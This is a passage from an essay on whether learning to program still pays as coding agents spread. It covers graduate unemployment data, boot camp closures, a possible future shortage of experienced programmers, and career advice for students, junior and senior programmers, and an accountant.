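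| Computer engineering | $90,000 | 15.8% | 7.8% |

About 75% of computer science graduates in the labour force were in work that normally requires a degree, compared with 50% of philosophy graduates and 58% of all graduates, if we apply the underemployment rate to those with jobs. News stories have focused on unemployment, which is lower among philosophy graduates. But a computer science graduate may hold out for a good job and be counted as unemployed, while a philosophy graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed.

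These figures are from 2024, before most employers had coding agents. More recent evidence is mixed. The Associated Press reports unemployment of about 7.1% among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026, *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*). An analysis by the research firm Burning Glass, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that job prospects for young computer science graduates had clearly worsened through the class of 2025 but were still better than for most other majors.

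A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), followed graduates into whatever jobs they found. After ChatGPT's release, graduates in the most AI-exposed majors became five percentage points less likely to have a job soon after graduating. Their early earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries such as shops and restaurants. These gaps narrowed as graduates changed jobs but did not close during the period studied. Hill (2026) notes in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that these graduates' earnings had already begun to weaken before ChatGPT, and that the study can't show how much of the declines AI caused.

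Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among all recent graduates in the summer of 2026, when many more employers were using AI, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an average across all subjects could easily hide a bad year for computer science. Unemployment among all recent graduates fell to 5.2% in the third quarter, its lowest in over a year, although underemployment rose slightly to 42.5%, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

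### Coding boot camps

Boot camps, which promise to turn beginners into employable programmers within months, were failing as a business before coding agents arrived. The education company 2U bought Trilogy, which ran boot camps for universities, for $750 million in 2019. It closed the business in December 2024 after enrolment fell by 40%, according to the investment bank Jackim Woods. Claude Code came out two months later, so agents can't have caused the closure, though weak hiring and earlier AI tools may have contributed.

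The programmes that remain are changing what they teach. Launchpad Philly began in 2022 by teaching coding to high-school students and recent graduates in Philadelphia. Redelmeier (2026) reports in *A program that taught Philly kids to code* that Launchpad is now overhauling its curriculum to cover AI skills and project management. That may be sensible, but the AI skills will probably need replacing sooner than the coding did.

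A university's name on a course gives students little protection. *A university-branded boot camp promised tech jobs. It delivered only debt* (Butrymowicz, 2026) describes the abrupt shutdown of a cybersecurity programme that respected colleges had supported. Before paying for any boot camp, an applicant should ask how many of last year's students now have the job it advertises.

### Will experienced programmers become scarce?

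Tracy Camp, who runs the Computing Research Association, told Hollingsworth and Forster that unless hiring changes, companies will have no mid-level people in a few years. Her association has urged industry leaders to invest in beginners.

Each company has a reason to leave training juniors to the others. A firm that hires a junior pays her salary and gives up some of its senior engineers' time to teach her. Once she is good, a competitor can offer her a little more money and benefit from the training. Juniors could accept lower pay while they learn, but they have rent and student loans to pay.

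Suppose there are 1,000 experienced programmers, 4% of them leave the occupation each year, and nobody replaces them. After five years, 815 are left. If employers still want 1,000, they will have to pay more, and anyone who has become experienced in the meantime will do very well. If better agents have cut the number employers want to 800, there will be no shortage.

Technical occupations have gone through such cycles before. In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman showed that students tended to choose engineering based on current salaries but graduated about four years later, so high pay led to a glut and low pay to a shortage. After the dot-com crash, computer science bachelor's degrees awarded in the United States fell from about 59,000 in 2004 to 38,000 in 2009, and technology companies spent much of the next decade competing for programmers. The current difficulties are also partly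 due to a glut. Hollingsworth and Forster report that the number of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024. If enrolment fell by 12.4% three years in a row, it would be down by about a third.

This time, agents could fill the gap before a new cohort does, so a student who expects a shortage to make her rich is counting on slow progress in AI. If she starts a degree in 2027, she will graduate in 2031 and have five years' experience in 2036. If the yearly risk that agents end the value of her skill is 5%, there is a 64% chance that it will still pay in 2036. If the yearly risk is 30%, the chance is about 7%.

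She also needs somewhere to gain the experience. If she learns to program anyway but never gets a programming job, she will have the skill in 2036 without the record that employers ask for. She could build some of that record by working for a small business or on an open-source project that people depend on.

### A student choosing a degree

A student who is going to university anyway should compare computer science with other subjects. The forecast matters less in that comparison, because the other subjects also take four years and agents may lower their value too. Based on the figures so far, computer science is still a reasonable choice for someone who is good at it and likes it, but it is a worse choice than in 2021 for someone who only wants a safe, well-paid job.

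The most robust plan is probably to learn both programming and a field that uses software, such as accounting or biology. Someone who does this can check agents' code if that is still necessary, and can describe problems in the field if agents come to need only a clear description. She will give up some depth in both subjects, and the plan won't help much if agents need almost no direction.

Within computer science, she should choose courses on databases, security and how large systems fail rather than courses that mostly teach one framework. She should also look for a degree that includes work for an employer. Georgia Tech professors, for example, found out what AT&T wanted from its interns and trained students for a month before their internships.

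### A junior programmer without a job

A graduate who can't find work has already learned the fundamentals, so the obvious use of her next hundred hours is learning to build with agents. In *AI Skills Are Redefining What Makes a Great Developer*, Ng says he looks for people who can build software rapidly with AI, use AI models in applications, and improve prototypes quickly. He has several times hired a new graduate with these skills over an experienced developer who still worked as people did in 2022. Because these skills go out of date so fast, she should learn them by building things she can show employers now, and make sure she can explain how they work.

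She may also be applying to the wrong companies. Jack Zemke, a computer science student at Tulane University, had sent out hundreds of applications when, at a conference, he told an employee of a civil engineering firm about a group project, an AI-powered search tool. The firm wanted help using AI and hired him. A year later, he moved to an AI start-up. Georgia Tech's recruiters have even heard from a forestry company. But a junior at such a firm may have no experienced programmer to learn from, and small companies often have no experience sponsoring work visas for foreign graduates.

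Another expensive qualification is harder to justify. It would delay her first pay cheque, and employers mostly want experience, which a certificate doesn't provide.

### An experienced programmer

Experienced programmers benefit most from keeping up with agents, since they can learn a new one quickly and already have work to use it on. Ng says the best developers he knows are experienced people who have done this. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that 30% of computer science knowledge is obsolete, and says the other 70% makes people productive when combined with knowledge of AI. This suggests that experienced programmers shouldn't drop their old skills. They also have to keep practising the ones they need for checking an agent's work, such as debugging.

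A programmer who mostly writes standard business code to other people's specifications is in the group Dash worries about. Learning Rust probably won't change that. She would do better to learn how her employer makes money and what its customers complain about, so that she can help decide what the software should do. However, some of this knowledge may be useful only to her current employer.

The value of learning also depends on her age. If she had five working years left, spending 1,000 hours on a new speciality like the fundamentals in the example would be worth about $38,000 instead of $84,000, while learning the AI tool would keep nearly all its value.

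### An accountant who builds her own tools

Some basic programming knowledge could help the accountant a lot, though she doesn't need to become a programmer. She could start with what a database is, who can read the data in it, how to write a test, and how to restore an earlier version when an agent breaks something. Suppose learning this takes 50 hours and makes her tools worth an extra $2,000 a year, and the knowledge has a half-life of five years. It is worth about $10,600, or $212 an hour. Even with the 30% risk, it is worth $82 an hour, so she should probably learn it whatever she believes about AI. If her employer doesn't pay her more for better tools, she gains only the time they save, and only if she gets to keep that time.

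The next 950 hours would bring her much less, because she would be learning things that agents already do well or that a programmer could occasionally do for her. If a tool will hold clients' bank details, she should pay a programmer to check it instead of spending a year learning to check it herself.
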